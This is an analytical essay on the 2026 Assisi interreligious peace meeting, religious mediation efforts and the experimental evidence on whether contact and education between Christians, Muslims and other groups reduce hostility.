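The anniversary meeting ran from 25 to 27 October 2026 under the title "Unarmed and Disarming Peace". The organisers expected about 5,000 people, including some 380 figures from religion, culture and politics. Forums on the second day covered subjects such as migration, nationalism and nuclear war. Leo had planned to attend, but he had surgery for lung cancer on 13 October, and his doctors advised against the helicopter flight.

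The organisers again kept the prayers apart. Catholic Culture's *Representatives of world religions gather in Assisi for peace meeting* reports that Christians were to pray in the basilica and non-Christians elsewhere. Kleyboldt counts 13 places set aside for Muslims, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and others. The organisers said the separation removed any danger of syncretism, a concern Joseph Ratzinger had raised. *Lo spirito di Assisi* (Pagliochini, 2026) describes how Bartholomew invited everyone to exchange a sign of peace at the end, and the leaders embraced.

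In his message, Leo described the "spirit of Assisi" as rejecting religious justifications of war and combining mediation, dialogue and prayer with creative action. He contrasted 1986 with the present, saying that after the Cold War many people trusted globalisation to bring peace, but that it provoked fundamentalist and nationalist reactions instead. He conceded that prayer may seem weak beside the powers of the world.

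The leaders' appeal also included the sentence "No war is holy". TRG Media's *Da Assisi appello perché il mondo 'non ceda alla logica della guerra'* (2026) prints long passages from it. The leaders asked governments to turn weapons and military budgets into water, food, schools, work and health care, and to free the world from the "nuclear nightmare". They mentioned AI once, in a list of challenges that all countries share. In the printed passages, they didn't blame any government for a war, which makes it easier for people from 53 countries to support the appeal but also lets every government ignore it more easily.

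### Whether the meetings have changed anything

The leaders claimed some credit for progress toward peace over the past forty years. They wrote that they had experienced the "historical force of prayer", and had seen the Berlin Wall fall, long wars end in agreements and nuclear arsenals shrink. These things did happen, and the number of nuclear warheads fell from roughly 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. But Reagan and Gorbachev began the reductions much more because of money, fear and Gorbachev's reforms than because of the prayers at Assisi.

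Prayer played a part in the fall of the Berlin Wall, though not through meetings like the one in Assisi. From 1982, people in Leipzig gathered on Mondays for peace prayers at the Lutheran church of Saint Nicholas, one of the few places in East Germany where they could speak fairly freely. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through the city after the prayers, and the police did not shoot. The Wall opened a month later. The prayers mattered politically because they gave opponents of the regime a place to meet every week, and because those who came were willing to take a risk.

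Riccardi is gloomy about the results. He told *Corriere della Sera* that the people who started the meetings in 1986 believed they could change the world, but war has become respectable again. His colleague Cesare Zucconi is more hopeful. In Kathpress' *Religiöses Friedenstreffen in Assisi soll Zeichen setzen gegen Krieg*, he says that governments have rehabilitated war because dialogue is missing, which makes meetings more important. He could be right, but forty years of meetings did not stop governments from rehabilitating war.

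The most realistic case for the meetings is that they make religious justifications for war harder to defend. A young Muslim or Christian who hears a preacher call for holy war can point to leaders of his own religion who reject the idea. The effect would be slow and hard to measure. Agreeing that no war is holy also does very little to bind a leader. Kirill agreed to this in 2023, and ten months later he led the council that proclaimed a holy war.

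### Religious mediators

The clearest success connected with Sant'Egidio was the negotiation to end Mozambique's civil war, which began in 1977 and killed up to a million people. The community had sent aid to the country and helped improve relations between its Marxist government and the Catholic Church. A Mozambican bishop, Jaime Gonçalves, had made contact with the rebels. In July 1990 both sides came to Sant'Egidio's headquarters in Rome, where Riccardi, Gonçalves, a priest named Matteo Zuppi and a representative of the Italian government mediated for 27 months. The parties signed a peace agreement on 4 October 1992 and held elections two years later.

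The mediators had no army and no economic interest in Mozambique, so neither side had much reason to fear them. Circumstances also helped, as the Cold War was over, South Africa was withdrawing its support for the rebels, drought had exhausted the country, and the UN sent thousands of peacekeepers. Smaller-scale fighting returned in 2013. Sant'Egidio can fairly claim to have made the agreement possible when other conditions were favourable, whereas there is no comparable evidence for the effect of a day of prayer.

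John Paul II had earlier helped avert a war between Argentina and Chile. In December 1978 Argentina was about to seize disputed islands in the Beagle Channel, at the tip of South America. Both governments accepted his offer to mediate, and within weeks his envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, had persuaded them to step back from war. They signed a treaty in 1984, after Argentina's military rulers had lost power. Both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic, which gave the Pope an authority he would not have had with, say, India and Pakistan.

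Zuppi, now a cardinal and the papal envoy for the war in Ukraine, completed his third mission to Moscow on 30 September 2026. On 16 October, Leo telephoned Vladimir Putin from his hospital room to ask for a ceasefire in Oleshky, a devastated city in southern Ukraine, so that food could get in and civilians could leave. He called President Zelensky three days later. ABC News reported that a local ceasefire had taken effect by 27 October. The timing suggests that Leo's request helped, but ABC did not report why the two armies agreed, and other negotiators may have been involved. Still, because Leo made a specific request to the two people who could grant it, outsiders can check whether it was met.

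### Those who stay away

Critics of interreligious meetings complain that the people fighting don't attend. The guest list in Assisi partly supports them. Kathpress' *Papst* and the Associated Press name Bartholomew and Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury, but no Russian or Iranian cleric. Others may have attended without being mentioned. Bartholomew is especially unlikely to persuade Kirill, because the Russian Orthodox Church broke off communion with him in 2018 over his support for an independent Ukrainian church.

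The complaint is weaker where clerics hold power. Ali Khamenei, whom the attackers killed on the first day of the Iran war, was both an ayatollah and the commander of Iran's armed forces. A meeting that included clerics close to Iran's government would reach people who make decisions about war. It would also give those clerics a public platform, and other guests might refuse to appear with them.

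Some former fighters have become mediators. Muhammad Ashafa, an imam, and James Wuye, a pastor, belonged to opposing militias in Kaduna in northern Nigeria. Wuye lost a hand in the fighting, and Ashafa lost his teacher and two cousins. They founded an interfaith mediation centre in 1995, and in August 2002 they helped Muslim and Christian leaders in Kaduna agree on a declaration against violence. Ashafa and Wuye had more credibility with young militiamen than any patriarch could have, but the declaration did not prevent further violence. Three months later, riots over a newspaper article about the Miss World contest killed more than 200 people in the city.

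*After Assisi, a Call to Turn Interfaith Dialogue Into Action* (Asagiri, 2026) describes a proposal made after the Assisi meeting by one participant, Alberto Aprea, who heads the Italian branch of the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai. Aprea wants religious communities, universities and civil groups to start at least one joint peace education project before the next meeting, in Genoa from 26 to 28 September 2027. Young people would help design it from the start. The Assisi meeting did not adopt the proposal.

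Aprea's model is Senzatomica, an Italian campaign against nuclear weapons. By his figures, its travelling exhibition has had nearly 500,000 visitors since 2011, more than 40% of them school pupils. He recognises that attendance proves little, and the campaign has hired evaluators to find out what visitors do afterwards. His proposal at least sets a deadline, so anyone can check in Genoa whether the groups have done what he proposes. But it would mostly reach Italian students and other volunteers, who are even further from the fighting than the leaders who met in Assisi.

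## Can education and contact between religions reduce hostility?

Leo's plans for education would reach far more people than the joint projects Aprea proposed after Assisi, because he wants every family, parish, school and workplace to take part. The plans depend on people becoming less hostile when they learn about other believers or work with them. Experiments in Iraq and Nigeria show that cooperation can change how people behave towards members of another religion. There is less evidence that it changes their opinions, and nobody has shown that it prevents wars.

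### What Leo asks for

Leo XIV wants people to form their consciences so that they are inwardly disposed to live in harmony. In Catholic teaching, conscience is a person's judgement of whether an act is right or wrong. It can be mistaken, so people have to keep forming it all their lives through study, prayer, advice and example. Someone with a well-formed conscience refuses to join in a hateful act even when no law forbids it. Leo expects this patient work to overcome hatred, resentment and indifference.

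He wants young people to learn to communicate responsibly and use discernment, which in practice would include asking whether a rumour is true before passing it on. He also said that education for peace "necessarily includes schooling in dialogue" (in the English text that Catholic Culture reproduces) and will last only if the whole People of God, the Church's name for all its members, shares the responsibility.

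Leo's short address did not propose a curriculum or a budget, or say how to judge whether the education had worked. His 2025 letter on Catholic education is not much more specific. In the passage printed by The Dialog, he gave Catholic educators three priorities: the interior life, a humane digital culture, and a peace that is "unarmed and disarming". For the third, he asked them to teach nonviolent language, reconciliation and bridge-building. The Church runs more than 200,000 schools, so even a small change in their lessons would reach tens of millions of children. In countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan, many pupils at Catholic schools are Muslims, so these schools can bring children of different religions together as well as teach them about each other.

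### Healing of memories

The plenary's programme listed the healing of memories under education and reconciliation. Communities hand down stories about what their neighbours once did to them, so a child can inherit a grievance against people he has never met. Healing such a memory requires each side to admit the wrongs it committed, withdraw false accusations, and change what it tells its children, but not to forget what happened.

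The Catholic Church has changed its teaching about Jews. For centuries, many Christians taught that the Jewish people as a whole were guilty of killing Christ. *Nostra aetate*, which began as John XXIII's attempt to heal relations with the Jewish people, says that nobody may blame Christ's death on all the Jews alive at the time, or on Jews today. *A Journey of Hope*, by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and two partner dicasteries, calls it the first official Church teaching to recognise Christianity's Jewish roots clearly.

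The change then had to reach classrooms. Rose Thering, an American Dominican sister, examined Catholic textbooks for a doctorate she completed in 1961 and found that many blamed the Jews for the crucifixion. When the Catholic scholar Eugene Fisher examined newer textbooks in the 1970s, he found them much more favourable to Jews, though some lessons about the Pharisees and the crucifixion were still unfair. Neither study measured what pupils came to think.

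This case was also unusually simple because the Church could correct its own false accusation without any action from the other side. After a civil war, both sides usually have real victims, and no single authority can change what everyone is taught.

An experiment in Sierra Leone shows that reconciliation after a civil war can help a community but harm its members' mental health. Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi studied 200 villages, half of which held public meetings where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. The researchers interviewed 2,383 people and reported in 2016 that those in villages with meetings forgave more readily, had more friends and gave more to community projects, but also had more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Both effects were still present almost three years later. A parish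 that wants to heal memories this way should have counsellors ready, because people who forgive may not feel better.

### The contact hypothesis

The American psychologist Gordon Allport set out the classic version of the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the people who meet have equal status, cooperate on a shared goal, and have the support of the law, custom or local authorities. Without those conditions, contact can have no effect or even increase prejudice. For example, a Muslim family that employs a Christian cleaner has daily contact with a Christian, but the unequal relationship can reinforce each side's belief that one group ranks above the other.

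By these conditions, the places where Leo wants dialogue are not equally promising:

| Place | Do people of different religions meet there? | Are they equals with a shared task? |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Mostly in mixed marriages, or when neighbours visit | Usually, but few families are mixed |
| Parish | Rarely, unless the parish invites them | Visitors are guests; a joint soup kitchen comes closer |
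| School | Yes, if it admits both | Classmates largely are |
| Workplace | Often, in mixed towns | Colleagues of the same rank are |

Families and parishes can teach respect for other religions, but their members usually belong to the same one, so schools and workplaces are better places for contact. However, segregated towns often have segregated schools, so contact may be least common where people need it most.

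The hypothesis is hard to test by comparing people who have friends in another group with people who don't. Those with such friends are nearly always less prejudiced, but tolerant people also make such friends more easily. Researchers can separate cause from effect by randomly assigning who meets whom. Until recently they had seldom done so in places that had been through a war, according to *Improving Tolerance through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

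### Football teams in Iraq

In June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, and about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Mousa (2020) writes in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* that this suspicion discouraged them from going home and increased support for self-defence militias.

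Mousa, a political scientist, worked with 51 amateur teams of displaced Christians. She gave each team a few extra players, choosing at random which teams got Muslims and which got more Christians. The teams then played in a league for two months. The all-Christian teams also played against Muslims, so the experiment tested the added effect of having Muslim teammates.

Christians with Muslim teammates behaved better towards other Muslim players. They were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, to register for a mixed team the next season, and to train with Muslims six months after the league ended. In *Building Tolerance*, an earlier version of the paper, Mousa put these differences at 16, 12 and 34 percentage points. The 12-point difference in registering is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the other two easily are. The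 difference in training is large, and it is the most convincing of the three because it reflects what players did half a year later, when nobody was assigning them to teams.

The change hardly extended to Muslims outside football. Players from mixed teams were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, where most people are Muslim, or to attend a mixed social event. Mousa also found no consistent effects on their attitudes toward Muslims in general. The earlier version had reported that players on mixed teams were more likely to believe that coexistence was possible, but they could believe that without liking Muslims more.

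A Christian who liked every Muslim in the league could still be afraid to return to Mosul, which the Islamic State had ruled for three years, so refusing to visit a restaurant there may show caution more than prejudice. Caution is a weaker explanation for not attending the mixed social event.

In IFLScience's report, Mousa claimed only that such friendships can leave "a small but important dent in people's everyday lives". An outside comment in Nature Asia described contact as a first step and recommended that participants also learn skills such as empathy and nonviolent communication in a place where they feel safe. Leo's combination of encounter and schooling in dialogue is close to this advice. Mousa's experiment can't show whether such training would have helped, because no team received it.

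### Computer classes in Kaduna

Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren tested the effects of contact between Christians and Muslims in Kaduna, the Nigerian city where Imam Ashafa and Pastor Wuye work. After riots in 2000, many Christians and Muslims there had moved to separate districts. Scacco and Warren recruited 849 young men from riot-prone neighbourhoods and offered most of them a free sixteen-week computer course. They randomly assigned some to mixed classes and others to classes with only their own religion. The rest got no course. The teachers taught computing and did not promote peace, so the students had less reason to tell researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

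Scacco and Warren reported in 2018 that the mixed classes had not reduced prejudice or changed the students' stereotypes about the other religion. But in games played for real money, men from the mixed classes discriminated less against people of the other religion than men from the single-religion classes did. In one game, each man decided how much of a sum to share with another person, and in another he could destroy some of that person's money. The recipients were strangers, so the difference extended beyond classmates, at least in a game.

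This result seems to come mainly from the single-religion classes, which made students discriminate more than men who got no course. Students in mixed classes were not much more generous than those men. Sixteen weeks of computer classes with others of their own religion apparently strengthened the men's loyalty to their group.

Leo should worry more about this finding than about the football players who stayed away from Mosul. Like the single-religion computer classes, most parish groups and many Catholic schools bring together people of only one religion. One important difference is that a priest can teach Catholics to respect Muslims, whereas the computing teachers did not try to teach respect for another religion. But a bishop who answers Leo's appeal by setting up study circles for Catholics could still strengthen their loyalty to each other rather than their goodwill toward other religions.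 He would do better to start with a project that needs Muslims or Hindus to take part from the first day.

### Hearts and hands

In the Vesak letter, Koovakad and Kodithuwakku wrote that peace disarms hearts before it disarms hands. But in Iraq and Kaduna, people mostly changed what they did while their opinions of the other group stayed about the same. *Building Tolerance* attributes the Iraqi results partly to changing norms about social contact. A man may train with Muslims because his friends now do, even if his view of Islam hasn't changed.

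The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck saw a similar pattern in Rwanda. For a year, groups of Rwandans listened to a radio drama about either two feuding communities or health. Those who heard the drama about the feud changed their views of what their community expected of them, for instance on intermarriage, and cooperated more, but their own beliefs about the causes of violence changed little.

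These results don't refute Leo, since a disposition may take longer than a football season to form, and Catholic moral teaching has long held that people acquire virtues by practising them. But his address starts with the heart and moves to behaviour, and a teacher might do better to start with behaviour. A child can share a laboratory bench with a Hindu classmate before he has any view of Hinduism.

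### Why friendship may not spread

Allport noticed that people who like one member of a disliked group often treat that person as an exception. A Christian goalkeeper can decide that his Muslim teammate Ahmed is not like other Muslims, and keep his opinion of them. The psychologists Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued in 1986 that liking spreads to the whole group only if people remain aware of each other's group membership during the contact. If the players see each other only as footballers, Ahmed's teammates learn nothing about Muslims from his good qualities.

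On this point, Leo's theology fits the psychology better than the advice to focus on what people have in common does. Two days after the plenary ended, he received participants in a congress on Saint Augustine that the dicastery had helped to organise. According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV recuerda que las diferencias entre religiones «no deben atenuarse»* (2026), he named some things religions share, such as the restlessness of the human heart before mystery, but said that people must not tone down the differences. He wanted a convergence that erases nobody's identity. He also warned that people can use religious belonging as a pretext for hardening their certainties and shutting down dialogue.

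When people talk openly as Muslims and Christians, a good experience can improve their view of the other religion, but a quarrel can damage it. A sensible teacher would therefore let pupils work together first and discuss their religions once they trust each other.

The benefits of contact may also spread more widely if it involves people who can speak for a whole community. Christopher Grady and colleagues reported in 2023 on a programme in Nigerian villages where farmers and cattle herders were in conflict. Farmers there are often Christian, and herders are mostly Muslim. Both sides formed committees, chose a project that both needed, and built it together. Everyone could see the result and knew that their own leaders had agreed to it. Trust improved even among villagers who had not taken part, although the estimate is uncertain because the number of communities was small.

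### How large the effects are, and how long they last

In 2019 Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed 27 experiments that randomly assigned contact between groups and measured the result at least a day later. Contact had a moderate average effect, reducing prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, so the typical participant ended up less prejudiced than about 65% of the people who had no contact. The effect was smaller for ethnic and racial prejudice than for some other kinds, such as prejudice against people with disabilities. None of the experiments on ethnic or racial prejudice tested adults over 25, the age group that includes almost all leaders who could start a war.

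Paluck, Donald Green and two colleagues published a broader review in 2021, covering 418 experiments on all methods of reducing prejudice. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, but they had little confidence in that figure because the larger experiments found much smaller effects. This pattern suggests that small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. About three-quarters of the experiments tested something brief, such as reading a text or imagining a conversation. Few followed people for months, so the average gives little evidence of whether the benefit lasts.

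School programmes can do better than a short exercise. In an experiment published in 2021, Sule Alan and colleagues tested a curriculum in Turkish primary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees. Teachers in randomly chosen schools spent several hours a week helping children to see situations from another person's point of view. These schools had less violence between pupils and more friendships between Turkish and Syrian children. Their pupils were also more trusting and generous towards anonymous children from other schools. This is the best evidence for Leo's belief in education, although almost all the children were Muslims, divided by nationality and language rather than religion.

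A study from Sri Lanka, Kodithuwakku's home country, followed people for longer. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage studied young Sinhalese, Tamils and Muslims who had spent four days together at a peace camp. A year later, the participants had more empathy for the other groups than similar young people who had not gone, and gave more money to poor children from those groups. The sample was small and the researchers did not select the participants at random, so they may have differed from the others from the start. The study appeared in 2005, and by the following year the civil war between the government and the Tamil Tigers had resumed. It continued until the army won in 2009.

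### From better relations to less war

The Sri Lankan campers may have remained friends throughout, but they had no say in whether the government and the Tigers fought. Critics of Leo's programme can object more generally that states and armed movements decide on wars for reasons such as territory, security and power, and that leaders often stir up hostility between ordinary people once they have decided. At Christmas in 1914, British and German soldiers on parts of the Western Front climbed out of their trenches, sang together and exchanged gifts. Their commanders forbade them to do it again, and the war went on for almost four more years. In Sarajevo, Muslims, Serbs and Croats shared apartment blocks and often intermarried, but Bosnian Serb forces still besieged the city in 1992.

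But leaders need soldiers who will fight, neighbours who will point out which houses to attack, and voters who will accept the losses. Contact can therefore do more to reduce violence when ordinary people carry out more of it. A riot in Kaduna requires hundreds of willing participants, and revenge killings in northern Iraq would depend heavily on the suspicions that Mousa describes. By contrast, the American and Israeli governments were able to attack Iran without needing their citizens to have quarrelled with Iranians. If governments fight more with machines, they will need fewer willing soldiers, and education will have even less influence over what those governments do.

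In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney compared three Indian cities prone to Hindu-Muslim riots with three similar but peaceful ones. In peaceful Calicut, in Koovakad's home state of Kerala, about 90% of the Hindus and Muslims he surveyed said their children played together, against 42% in violent Aligarh. But Varshney concluded that friendly neighbours are not enough to prevent riots in a large city. The peaceful cities also had business associations, trade unions and clubs with members from both religions. When a rumour started, these members had a strong interest in stopping it and already knew whom to contact.

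Varshney could not assign clubs to cities at random, so peace may have helped the clubs grow as well as the clubs helping to keep the peace. Steven Wilkinson, another political scientist, gave more weight to the state. He argued in *Votes and Violence* (2004) that Indian riots last when the authorities let them, and that state governments order the police to stop riots when they need Muslim votes. The two explanations are compatible, because a mixed association of merchants can put pressure on a government as well as calm a crowd. But a parish dialogue group without political influence could not do either of these things.

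Education seems to help more with keeping peace between states than with making it. France and West Germany founded a joint youth office in 1963, which has since sent millions of young people on exchanges. The two governments were already allies in NATO and partners in the European Economic Community, so the exchanges cannot explain why they stopped fighting. They may help explain why no serious politician in either country has since been able to win votes by proposing another war between them. Integral disarmament also works best when a political settlement first gives people reason to trust each other and education then makes that trust normal.

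### The dicastery's scholarships and conferences

The dicastery does relatively little teaching itself. Its main educational programme is the Nostra Aetate Foundation, set up in 1990, which pays for young people of other religions to study Christianity at the pontifical universities in Rome. According to Exaudi, the foundation chooses people already active in dialogue who return to that work at home. It also gives grants to local dialogue projects and raises its own money.

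A Muslim teacher who has spent a year among Catholic students can correct pupils' mistakes about Christianity for decades, so a few scholarships could have wide effects. But scholars who already believe in dialogue need the least persuading. The arrangement is also one-sided, because the scholars learn about Christianity while the Catholics around them may learn about Islam or Buddhism only in passing. Exaudi's profile does not give the number of scholars or describe what they did afterwards.

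In 2026 the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue put more visible effort into conferences. *Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jains and Sikhs in Europe* (2026) reports that, at the end of the June meeting in Rome with Buddhists, Hindus, Jains and Sikhs, participants said believers should promote peace through concrete actions and hoped their cooperation would inspire wider society. The communiqué does not specify any action or who would carry it out. Before the August colloquium with Confucians at Sogang University in Seoul, the dicastery's *Christian–Confucian Dialogue for Building an Ideal Society* (2026) announced that the organisers expected to end with a call for cooperation in education, ethical formation and peacebuilding. The November congress on Augustine included a round table with Jewish, Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim and Chinese voices.

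Most speakers at these meetings were scholars and religious leaders, who can write textbooks and train teachers. But Leo told the plenary that Catholics cannot leave dialogue to specialists. In *A Journey of Hope*, the three dicasteries themselves describe the "pedagogy of dialogue", or how people learn it, as something "to be developed further".

Kodithuwakku also discussed technology in education at a September conference in Bali run by the papal educational foundation Scholas Occurrentes. He said AI should become "a means of strengthening encounter" and not replace it, according to Catholic Culture's *Scholas Occurrentes, Vatican official ponder ‘AI and human meaning’*. A 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues offers some support for this. When an AI model suggested politer ways to phrase messages in online arguments about gun control, people felt better understood and were more willing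 to respect the other side's view, without changing their own. The participants were Americans who argued for a few minutes, and nobody knows whether such help would work between religious communities that are mourning their dead.

None of the published accounts of these programmes reports a measured result. The dicastery considers the programmes successful because participants met, listened and wished to continue. That is a reasonable standard for diplomacy, but it does not show whether hostility fell in the places participants went home to. Kodithuwakku's review of the past four years may have contained figures, but the dicastery has not published it.

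The foundation could learn more fairly easily. If it has more good applications for local grants than it can afford, it could choose among them by lottery. A year later, it could ask people in the towns that received grants and the towns that didn't whether they had worked with, hired or visited anyone of the other religion. There may be too few grants for a precise answer in the first year, but the foundation could add to the results with each new round of grants.
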